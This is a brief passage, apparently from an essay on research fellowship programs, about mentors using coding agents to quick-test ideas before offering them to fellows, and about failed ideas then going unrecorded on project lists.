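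Mentors will probably change their behavior sooner than programs do. Many have used fellows to try ideas they had no time for, and some can now give a rough idea to a coding agent and get an answer within days. They may then offer fellows only the ideas that need a person's judgment or that have already passed a quick test. Either would make better use of a fellow's time. But ideas that failed the quick test would never appear on the project lists that Garg counted, and other researchers might try them again without knowing they had failed.
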